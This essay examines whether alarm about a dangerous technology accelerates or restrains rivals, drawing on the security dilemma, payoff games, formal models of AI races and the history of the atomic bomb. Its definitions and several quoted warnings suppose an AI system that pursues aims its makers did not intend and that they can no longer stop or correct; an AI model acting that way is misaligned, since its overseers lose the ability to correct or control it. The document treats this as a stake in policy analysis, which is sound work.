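# When alarm about a dangerous technology speeds up a race instead of slowing it: nuclear weapons, Sputnik and advanced AI

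## Why might seeing a danger clearly make rivals hurry?

In a technology race, states or companies go faster or take fewer precautions because they expect a rival to develop the technology first. Restraint means slowing, limiting or forgoing a technology, alone or by agreement, because of its danger. People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence disagree about whether widespread alarm would lead to a race or to restraint.

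Four terms are central to their disagreement. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and they can no longer stop or correct it. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones.

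One common hope is that leaders fail to act on AI risk mainly because the danger is not yet common knowledge, so a clear enough alarm would bring restraint. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, is the usual source for this diagnosis. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley gave eight groups of three students a questionnaire and let smoke into the room. Five groups did nothing, even once the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. In later versions, a student alone responded 75% of the time, while a student sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded 10% of the time. In Yudkowsky's view, people check how others are reacting before they show fear, and they see only calm faces because everyone is trying to look calm.

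Smoke seeping under a door is a surer sign of fire than a ringing alarm, but the alarm lets people leave without looking foolish, because everybody knows that everybody has heard it. Yudkowsky thought AGI would never have such an alarm, because people could dispute every sign of its approach until very near the end. He was criticizing researchers who put off safety work, and he made no promises about how governments would react to an alarm. But his argument easily leads to the hope that, if only common knowledge of the danger is missing, supplying it will make people retreat.

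A warning about AI differs from a warning about a burning building, where nobody gains by being the last to leave. Anyone who hears that AI could overturn the world also learns that AI is powerful, and whoever has AGI first might gain a great deal.

In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, Holden Karnofsky (2023), who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined the AI company Anthropic, described how warning people about AI can lead them to hurry. He imagined someone trying to convince a friend that AI could be enormously powerful within their lifetimes and that building it carelessly could be disastrous. The conversation starts with AI's power, because the friend won't care about carelessness without first believing in that power. Power is also the easier point to grasp. The friend accepts it, decides that the right people had better build AI before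 the wrong ones do, and goes to help. Karnofsky thought a bare warning that AI is dangerous carries much the same risk, since "dangerous" tends to imply "powerful". He worried most about national-security circles, whose attitude he summed up as "If AI is dangerous, we've gotta build it first". He wrote that he had seen this happen in several significant cases but gave no examples, so the evidence here is the word of one well-placed observer. He also did not think that warnings had done more harm than good overall.

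### Belief in power and belief in hazard

"Recognising the danger" conflates two beliefs, a belief in power, that whoever has the technology will dominate those who lack it, and a belief in hazard, that whoever builds it may lose control of it. A leader who believes only in the power has a reason to hurry, while one who believes only in the hazard has a reason not to build the technology. The essay *AI as a Trojan horse race* illustrates holding both beliefs with rival cities that haul wooden horses through their own gates, each determined to get its horse in before its enemies do, though nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers.

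Both beliefs appeared in a single news story in September 2026, when AI companies were asking for a slowdown. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, who wrote that a genuine loss of control was entirely possible if nobody acted. It also quoted the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who ruled out a pause, saying that China would not pause. If China pulled ahead on AI, he said, "then nothing else matters". Bessent was also alarmed by the technology's power, but specifically by its power in Chinese hands.

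Countries have little reason to race for a technology unless they believe it will bring them power. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives electricity as an example. Thomas Edison got rich from it, but it did not change the balance of power between nations, and today every developed country has it. A leader who thinks of AI as the next electricity can comfortably let another country go first. This creates a problem for campaigners who warn about losing control of AI. Leaders have to stop thinking of AI as an ordinary technology before that warning sounds plausible, but once they do, coming second also looks frightening.

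One participant in *AGI and mainstream culture*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, objected that campaigners mostly spread awareness of the risk, not of the capability, and that nobody knows whether awareness among top politicians would lead to an arms race or cooperation. That is indeed uncertain, but the objection assumes that listeners grasp the risk campaigners have in mind, whereas the listeners in Karnofsky's story come away with a different idea.

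### The security dilemma

Fear can drive a contest even between parties who want nothing from each other. Herz (1950) called this the "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, written with the early nuclear stand-off in mind. When groups live side by side with no authority above them, each has to worry that another will attack or dominate it, so each gathers power to be safe. That makes the others less safe, and they prepare for the worst in turn. Because no group ever feels entirely secure, they all keep gathering power.

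In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) worked out when this cycle moves quickly and when it barely moves. He wrote that a security dilemma exists when many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy inevitably threatened any country with a coast, colonies or overseas trade. Leaders who do not understand the dilemma make it worse, because a government sure of its own innocence will read a rival's fear as proof of bad intentions. When asked in 1949 about the treaty that founded NATO, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the proverb about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them.

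Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether offence has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own. If defence is stronger, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one and the contest settles down, but if offence is stronger, waiting for clear evidence of a threat may mean waiting too long. The second is whether observers can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. A country that relies on fixed fortifications, for example, reassures its neighbours because it cannot use them to invade.

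Jervis called the world "doubly dangerous" when offence has the advantage and offensive measures look like defensive ones, because states that only want to keep what they have must then behave like aggressors. He called it "doubly stable" when defence has the advantage and states can tell the two kinds of measure apart. If defence has the advantage but the measures look alike, the security dilemma persists in a milder form. If offence has the advantage but states can tell the measures apart, peaceful states can recognise one another and get some warning of an attack, though the attack may still succeed.

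An AI that conferred a decisive strategic advantage would belong in the worst of these worlds. By definition, no defence would hold against its owner, and from outside, a data centre training a model for drug research looks much like one training a model for cyberattacks. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, describes traditional arms control as ill-suited to AGI. One alternative in the collection, an "AI cartel", would separate military from civilian applications, in effect trying to make the two distinguishable from outside.

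Jervis's history suggests that whether seeing a situation clearly makes it safer depends on the situation. Before 1914, European leaders wrongly believed that offence had a large advantage. Had they known how strongly trenches and machine guns would favour defence, they would have prepared to defend themselves and had no reason to mobilise first. In the 1950s, both nuclear powers relied on bombers and missiles that were vulnerable to surprise attack, so whoever struck first stood to gain. Jervis thought the decade would have been even more dangerous if leaders had understood this, because they would have felt more pressure to strike, especially in a crisis. When they did come to understand it, they had time to act, and the understanding helped persuade them to replace the vulnerable weapons, which made both sides safer.

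### When the rival really is aggressive

All this assumes that neither side is out for gain. When one side is, students of war contrast two models, which an MIT course handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017), sets out together. In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes its rival, expecting better behaviour. The rival, angered or frightened, behaves worse, which seems to call for more punishment. The security dilemma is one source of such spirals, though Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, uses the word for any conflict that feeds on itself. In the deterrence model, the state instead makes the mistake of conceding, and the rival takes this as a sign of weakness, demands more, and then disbelieves the warning that finally comes. The remedy is conciliation in the spiral model and firmness in the deterrence model, and a state that follows the wrong model makes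 things worse.

Jervis took the deterrence model seriously. Because many in Britain believed that the First World War had been avoidable, they were ready to see Hitler as a man with limited grievances, and they followed a policy that suited this mistaken view of Germany. According to the handout, firmness is safest when the other side is an aggressor and knows it, and concessions are riskier when they add to the rival's ability to take more. Conceding a lead in AI would carry this risk if the lead helped the rival build still better AI. A leader who sees the rival as an aggressor will hear a call for restraint as a call to appease.

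The rival's conduct seldom shows which model applies. Jervis (2001) pointed out in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or from fear of loss, and that if behaviour gave the answer, states would recognise a security dilemma when they were in one. Historians need the archives to tell, and even then they disagree. Jervis also described a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would gladly give up expansion in return for safety but cannot get safety on any terms, because of technology, shifting power or events outside their control. In that case, better understanding does not help either side escape the dilemma.

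### Two games

Game theory separates the cases more sharply. Two states, A and B, each choose to race or to hold back, and the numbers below are A's payoffs, higher being better. B's situation is the mirror image. The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3 | 1 |
| A races | 4 | 2 |

A scores one point more by racing, whatever B does (4 rather than 3 if B holds back, 2 rather than 1 if B races). The same is true for B, so both race and score 2 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had held back.

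The assurance game, which Jervis calls the Stag Hunt after a story in Rousseau, has the 3 and the 4 the other way round:

| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4 | 1 |
| A races | 3 | 2 |

Both sides now prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, and A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. Let *p* be the probability that B holds back. On average, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Holding back does at least as well as racing when 1 + 3*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is at least 50%.

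A fire alarm raises *p*, the probability each side assigns to the other's restraint, by letting everyone see that everyone else has understood the danger. That can change what both sides do in the assurance game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing is one point better at every value of *p*. Alarm can also lower *p*. Jervis noted that a hunter who voices doubts about the others gives them reason to doubt the hunter. Similarly, a minister who announces that the rival will never pause gives the rival reason to doubt that the minister's own country will.

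The 50% threshold depends on these particular numbers. Let *L* be what A loses by holding back alone when it could have raced too (here 2 − 1 = 1), and *G* what A gains by joining in restraint when it could have raced alone (here 4 − 3 = 1). As long as both are positive, the threshold is *L* / (*L* + *G*). Believing that the technology is powerful mainly raises *L*. If holding back alone means subjugation, worth −7 instead of 1, then *L* is 9 and A needs to be 90% sure that B will hold back. If A also comes to value winning the race above shared restraint, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and no degree of confidence in B is enough to make restraint A's better choice. The American quarrel over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb was partly about the size of *L*. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety would survive a Soviet lead, while one supporter,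 whom Jervis quotes, thought that a Soviet lead made catastrophe "all but certain".

Belief in the hazard, by contrast, gives rivals a reason to hold back. To represent the chance that the builder loses control and everyone suffers, we can subtract 3 from every outcome of the prisoner's dilemma in which anybody races. Mutual restraint is still worth 3, but racing alone falls to 1, both racing to −1 and holding back alone to −2. A now prefers to hold back if B does, which makes this an assurance game. A does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is above one third.

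If B races, A still does better by racing (−1) than by holding back (−2). Belief in the hazard therefore restrains A only if A expects B to hold back, and if B believes only in the technology's power, B will race whatever A does. Subtracting the same 3 whether one side races or both assumes that a second racer adds no danger, a simplification not used in models with explicit safety choices. If a second racer adds enough danger, A does better by holding back even if B races.

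Inspection can help in the assurance game, as Jervis argued, because it gives each side grounds for a higher *p*. Dividing one large bargain into many small ones can also help, because it keeps the loss from any single betrayal small. But someone first has to raise mutual restraint as an option. In 1903 a British army memorandum on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan compared what would happen if Britain built, if Russia built, and if both built. It favoured building. Jervis observed that it never mentioned the possibility of neither side building, and that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

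Both tables also assume that the players would rather hold back together than race together, and Karnofsky doubts that this is true of AI. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he rejected the common view that everyone in AI development wants to slow down but feels forced to race. The companies' pleas of September 2026 are some evidence against him, at least about what they say they want. If he is right about even one of the leading competitors, that competitor would keep racing despite a guarantee that the others would hold back, and inspection would not stop it.

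## What do formal models of technology races say about knowing more?

The payoff tables above give each state only two choices, to race or to hold back. Real competitors can also race more or less carefully, and they seldom know how far along the others are. Economists and political scientists have built models with both features. Most examine what happens when competitors learn more about each other. A smaller group, mostly from 2025 and 2026, examines what happens when competitors change their minds about the danger.

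### The Armstrong model

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that was published in a journal in 2016. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

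A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The number *e*, called enmity, ranges from 0, when a team does not care who wins, to 1, when it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The other number, μ, measures how much skill matters. Dropping every precaution moves a team ahead in the race by at most one point, so skill nearly always decides the race when μ is 10, while a reckless team can beat a much more skilled one when μ is below 1.

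Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research in 2013, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Since all the teams are in the same position, they all choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*, so the cut gains it ε*es*/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε, so its expected loss is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*) if μ is less than *en*, and zero otherwise.

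If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful because they will probably win anyway. Weak teams take chances, since they can win only if every other team is weak too. With two teams, a team of capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*) or 1, whichever is smaller. The danger comes from races in which both teams happen to be weak.

If every team knows every team's capability, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the two best teams. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while conceding is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*. Any more caution would tempt the runner-up to overtake, so the leader chooses Δ/*e* (or total safety if the gap is larger than *e*), which is low when the gap is narrow, however capable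 the leader is.

Take two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2. If nobody knows any capability, *s* = 2/(1 × 2) = 1 and there is no risk. If each team knows only its own capability, its safety level is half that capability. The better team's capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the risk is 33%. If both capabilities are public, the gap between them is larger than 1 in a quarter of races, and those races are safe. In the rest, the leader gives up some safety, and the average risk over all races is 42%. The three cases differ only in what the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, Bostrom's term for harm that comes from true information.

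The next table adds two more settings, both with μ = 1, so that corner-cutting matters more.

| Risk of disaster, two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Halving enmity (*e*) from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk in every column. At *e* = 1 and μ = 1, two teams run the same risk whether each knows only its own capability or also knows the other's. At *e* = 0.5, they are safer if they also know each other's. The risk is lowest throughout when neither team knows any capability, including its own.

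With five teams instead of two, the risks in the top row rise to 60%, 67% and 67%. So if alarm draws new competitors into a race, it can add to the danger even if nobody learns anything about anyone's progress. But when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, extra teams make the race safer, because a weak team is less likely to win.

### Knowing the rival and knowing the hazard

These results are about knowledge of capability. Every team in the model knows from the start exactly how likely a disaster is at each level of safety and how bad it would be, so the model does not directly support the claim that warnings about AI are dangerous. It is more relevant to published test scores, leaked progress reports and intelligence about a rival's laboratories.

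Warnings could still enter the model through enmity, although Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss this. Enmity is how much worse a rival's victory is than your own, divided by how much worse a disaster is than your own victory. A head of government might value winning at 10 and both a rival's victory and a disaster at −10. Both differences are then 20, so *e* = 1. If a warning persuades this leader that a disaster would mean extinction, worth −30, *e* falls to 20/40 = 0.5. With two such leaders and μ = 1, the race moves from the middle row of the table to the bottom row. If the leader instead concludes that a rival's victory would mean permanent subjugation, worth −30, and still values a disaster at −10, *e* rises to 40/20 = 2.

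On this reading, enmity rises with belief in a decisive strategic advantage and falls with belief in a shared catastrophe. A warning that conveys both could raise or lower enmity, depending on which belief it changes more.

A team with an enmity of 2 would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues mention such teams but leave them out of their analysis. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also keep enmity below 1 in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), because the leaders of two rival states might both prefer the other's global hegemony to the annihilation of both countries. That is plausible if a disaster means annihilation. These models do not cover a leader who pictures an AI disaster as a very bad industrial accident and defeat as the end of the nation, because that leader's enmity is above 1.

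Lower enmity makes teams more careful once they are racing, but it can also make them less afraid to start. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) presents a model in which states treat conquest by a rival as equal to destruction by AI, but acknowledges that real states would probably prefer to be conquered. Because losing the race would then be less terrible, breaking an agreement could be more tempting, especially when the chance of catastrophe is low.

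### Does a small lead decide the race?

In the Armstrong model the highest score always wins, however small the lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces this rule with a weighted lottery. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]. The decisiveness of the race, *m*, determines how much a lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when *m* is 6 and 99% when *m* is 50. The Armstrong model is the case in which *m* is infinite.

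When luck also affects the race, making capabilities public leads states that turn out to be close to cut corners to get ahead, as before, but leads states that turn out to be far apart to compete less. If small leads decide the race, the first effect is stronger and public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. Otherwise, public knowledge is often safer. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge becomes more dangerous when *m* rises above about 6. The extra danger does not keep growing as *m* rises further. For the same enmity and μ, the Armstrong formulas give a risk of just under 50% whether capabilities are private or public.

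This correction is substantial because the original finding had seemed to favour secrecy between rivals whenever enmity was high. In an earlier draft of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) objected that the finding depended on extreme assumptions, including that the tiniest advantage guarantees victory and that only the winner can cause a disaster. When they allowed the loser's carelessness to cause a disaster too, both sides took fewer precautions, because each got less of the benefit of its own precautions.

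Alarm can also do harm by making leaders believe the race is more decisive (a higher *m*), even if it tells them nothing about rivals' capabilities. Risk generally rises with *m*, because states have more reason to cut corners when doing so is more likely to bring victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect leaders to believe in a high *m* when they think progress will be fast and its path clear. In their draft's AI examples, *m* is high if everyone comes to think that scaling up known methods will produce transformative AI, but low, with a calmer race, if there are many possible routes and nobody knows which will work. So a warning that AGI is close and that the way to build it is known could make states less careful even if it never mentions a rival. The published paper therefore cautions against unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress. Its example, the excitement over large language models,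 is less convincing now, and the caution does not apply where such a forecast is correct.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with past races. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990, and its rivals did not rush to match a programme whose progress they could not see. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but could see how far behind the nuclear powers they were, and stayed out. In the missile race of the late 1950s, Soviet boasts that nobody could check helped convince the US Air Force that it was behind, and the United States built quickly. These cases fit the model, but the authors chose them as illustrations, and they have other explanations. Argentina and Brazil also had international retaliation to fear.

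### The frustrated laggard

In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a race is most dangerous when two well-informed rivals are close. Stafford and colleagues found conditions under which a gap between rivals is more dangerous. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. Waiting is worthwhile because a state that knows more can get the same performance more safely.

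A laggard with primitive technology waits because it has little to gain by deploying it, and a laggard that could live with losing also waits. A laggard is dangerous when its enmity is high and its technology is just good enough to give it a real chance of winning. It gambles now, but would become more careful if it caught up. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is behind, but not hopelessly, and can win only by cutting across the track. Telling a state that it is losing can therefore calm or provoke it, depending on how much it minds losing and how far behind it is.

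Stafford and colleagues use the same model to work through an example with enmity at 0.3 and one state ahead. If deploying the most powerful available version carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster, both states always deploy it. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard may wait. Above about 20%, both may wait, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy only the weaker, safer version. The overall chance of disaster can therefore fall when the technology becomes *more* dangerous. They conclude that modest progress in safety research can tempt states to use a technology they would otherwise have left alone.

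If the percentages stand for what both states believe, the example also applies to alarm. A warning that raised their estimate from 10% to 15% would change nothing, while one that raised it from 15% to 25% could stop them both. When enmity is higher, the estimate has to rise further before they hold back. The stronger warning might still not stop them, because the model often has several possible outcomes and Stafford and colleagues report the least risky. Even so, the example suggests that alarm may need to be strong to have any effect.

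### When beliefs about the hazard change

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, gives the clearest statement of how much alarm is enough to slow a race. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. If both keep to the baseline, each has a 50% chance of reaching AGI first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x* and its own rises to 1 − *x*. Let *V* be how much more it is worth to come first than second, and *c* the loss to each country if either accelerates. A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)*V* and loses *c*.

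The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than *c*, and in an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if it is smaller. With *V* = 8 and *x* = 0.25, the gain is 2. Two governments that put *c* at 1 will race, and two that put it at 3 can hold back together. But to hold back they need to agree on the hazard, and the model assumes that they do. If one puts *c* at 3 and the other at 1, both will accelerate, as in the earlier payoff tables when only one side believes in the hazard.

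The more worried government accelerates anyway because, once its rival has accelerated, it faces the same harm *c* whatever it does, and accelerating still gains it 2. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds its model on this point. In that model, a catastrophe hurts every player equally, so the harm cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. The result is a "suicide region", in which players who fully understand the hazard rush to deploy even though they expect to end up worse off than if nothing had happened.

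That bleak conclusion depends on the assumption that one player's waiting does nothing to reduce the danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slower pace in September 2026, drops that assumption. The two economists model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no danger until the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. After that, the danger stays the same or rises as the firm's lead over safety research grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A leader that pauses therefore makes both firms safer, at least until the other catches up.

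When the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium among strategies that depend only on the current state of play. When it is high, pacing replaces racing as the equilibrium, and firms wait for safety research to catch up. At intermediate levels, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. The firms in the model care only about profit, so they can show restraint without any moral motive.

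Suppose, for example, that the hazard is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research, that profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race, and that safety research moves at half the top speed of development. If the hazard is above 5% a year (half of 10%), the firms do better pacing together than racing together, but they may still race because each may expect the other to.

Fudenberg and Koh also reach the opposite conclusion about secrecy. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more attractive and pacing harder to sustain. The conclusions differ because teams in the Armstrong model choose once, so they can use knowledge of a rival only to adjust their own recklessness, whereas firms that can watch each other and respond can use it to keep a bargain.

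*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to modelling alarm itself. Two states each either pause or race towards superintelligence, and they treat racing as carrying a 15% risk of catastrophe. The main variable is how bad the states think losing control would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely. Both race if they think it would not be very bad, and both pause if they think it would be bad enough. At intermediate values, either mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, so the outcome depends on trust, or the state in front pauses while the one behind takes the chance to race.

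Two other beliefs push states towards racing in this model. The more they expect the winner to gain over the loser, the worse losing control has to look before they pause. Confidence that superintelligence can be built also encourages racing, while some doubt widens the range of conditions in which a pause makes sense.

Roussel and colleagues argue that rising fear of losing control is making a moratorium more plausible. As evidence they cite open letters from researchers and opinion polls, including one from 2023 in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. This is weak support for a claim about states, because it comes from scientists and the public, not from the people who would order a pause. Another problem is that the model changes one belief at a time, while a warning that superintelligence is feasible, would dominate the world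 and might escape control changes all three beliefs, and two of those changes favour racing.

Warnings often add that AGI is near. Abraham and colleagues have a second version of their model, in which countries keep investing, round after round, until AGI arrives. They note that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, because the profits from steady progress then count for more. Their formula implies this only when the gain from accelerating is larger than *c*, so a short timeline strengthens whichever motive was already stronger. When *c* is larger, a nearer arrival makes cooperation easier because the catastrophe outweighs the prize.

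Two other recent works also find that hazard can change the incentives in a race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, by another RAND author, Root (2026), begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China that leads to mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse, but adding existential and systemic risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy once the payoffs include the risk of losing control.

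### What the models leave out

All of these models treat a state or a company as a single decision-maker. They leave out ministries that win bigger budgets by stressing the threat from abroad, and scientists who resign in protest. The players also don't argue about the hazard or learn of it from a competitor who would benefit if they slowed down. Abraham and colleagues list several omissions, including differing perceptions, the possibility that a laggard could benefit from the leader's efforts, and the possibility that small accidents could turn the public against whoever was moving fastest. Emery and colleagues point out that their players always know what safety work consists of and need only decide how much of it to do. In AI, working out what safety work should consist of is an open research problem.

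Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues, and Stafford and colleagues all fix the contestants in advance and give them no budget to increase. This is the most important omission for a study of alarm. In these models, frightening news can make the contestants more or less careful, but it cannot lead a government with no programme to start one.

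## How did fear of the atomic bomb lead to building it, and then to an arms race?

In the summer of 1939 no government had a serious programme to build an atomic bomb. Ten years later the United States had about 170 bombs and the Soviet Union had just tested its first. Scientists issued warnings throughout that decade. Governments eventually built the bomb in response to warnings that an enemy might get it first, and mostly went on building despite warnings about the race that would follow.

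### The fear of a German bomb

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, and physicists in other countries soon learned of it. A splitting nucleus releases energy and neutrons, which can split other nuclei, so a large enough mass of uranium might sustain a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, feared that Hitler could use one to build a bomb. He and two fellow émigrés, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt on 2 August 1939.

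Einstein was cautious in *Einstein-Szilard Letter* (1939). He thought a chain reaction was almost certainly within reach, but he called a bomb only "conceivable" and suspected it would be too heavy for an aircraft. He suggested that President Roosevelt appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, secure uranium ore and find money for their laboratories. He turned to Germany only in the last paragraph, noting that it had stopped selling ore from the Czech mines it had seized. Roosevelt appointed a committee, whose first grant was $6,000. According to the notes in *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997), Einstein later called the letter "the greatest mistake" of his life. He was probably too hard on himself, because the American effort moved slowly for the next two years.

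The argument that did move governments came from two refugee physicists in Birmingham. In a memorandum for the British authorities, *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) calculated that about a pound of uranium-235, the rare light form of the metal, would be enough for a bomb as powerful as 1,000 tons of dynamite. They had no information that Germany was working on one, but the theory was in print, so Germany might well be, and a plant for separating the uranium could be too small to attract attention. They argued that no shelter would protect a city and that the best reply to a German bomb was the threat of a British one. Because separation would take months, waiting for proof of a German bomb would leave Britain too late to respond, so they wanted it to start at once, even if it never meant to attack anyone with the weapon. They doubted that Britain should use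 it that way, because the radioactivity would kill large numbers of civilians.

Apart from the war itself, this argument did not depend on what Germany was doing. Frisch and Peierls were describing what Jervis later called a doubly dangerous world, in which the possibility of a rival programme is reason enough to start one. They also made the bomb look much closer than it was by underestimating how much uranium it would need. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima contained about 140 pounds.

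The British government set up a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to check the idea. Sixteen months after the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, the MAUD Committee (1941) reported that its members had begun with "more skepticism than belief" but now thought a bomb was possible. They estimated that 25 pounds of uranium-235 would be as destructive as 1,800 tons of TNT, that a plant making three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. They recommended giving the work the highest priority, and their case no longer depended on the threat from Germany. They wrote that the effort would not be wasted even if the war ended first, since "no nation would care to risk being caught without a weapon" so decisive.

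The report reached Washington in 1941 and gave Roosevelt's science advisers specific plans from scientists they trusted. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* credits it with helping the American effort "turn the corner". In November a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) told the Academy's president that fission bombs might become the predominant factor in war within a few years. Roosevelt backed a full effort, and in 1942 the US Army took it over as the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves.

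Americans had heard about the danger of a German bomb in 1939. By 1941 they also had a design for a bomb, an estimated cost and an expected completion date. Fear of Germany seems to have produced a crash programme only once people believed the bomb would work.

### What happened when the German threat vanished

The Allies had reasons to think Germany was ahead, including the German discovery of fission and evidence about heavy water, a substance useful in some reactors, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. But Germany never built a large industrial programme. By the end of 1942, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, though they continued their research. The historian Mark Walker warns against concluding that there was nothing to fear. He argues in *Heisenberg,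 Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* that the German work was a weapons programme and that its scientists knew what they were doing, which would mean that the Allies overestimated the size of a real rival programme.

The Germans were much less alarmed about a rival bomb and did not hurry to build their own. Their physicists tended to assume that they led the world. Complacency is only part of the explanation, though, because the armaments ministry wanted weapons in time for the war it was fighting, and shortages of labour and materials also counted against a crash programme.

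In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team, the Alsos Mission, entered Strasbourg behind the advancing army. According to HistoryNet, the captured German scientists would not talk, but the team's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found many of their papers, including correspondence with Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon.

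The Manhattan Project did not slow down at this point, which suggests that fear of Germany was not the only thing driving it. One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left. He was a Polish physicist who had joined the British team at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The Independent quoted what he wrote about 1939: "My fear was that someone would put the idea into practice". He had wanted a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. In *Rotblat Account*, he describes a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. He was writing some forty years later and could not vouch for the exact words. When he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

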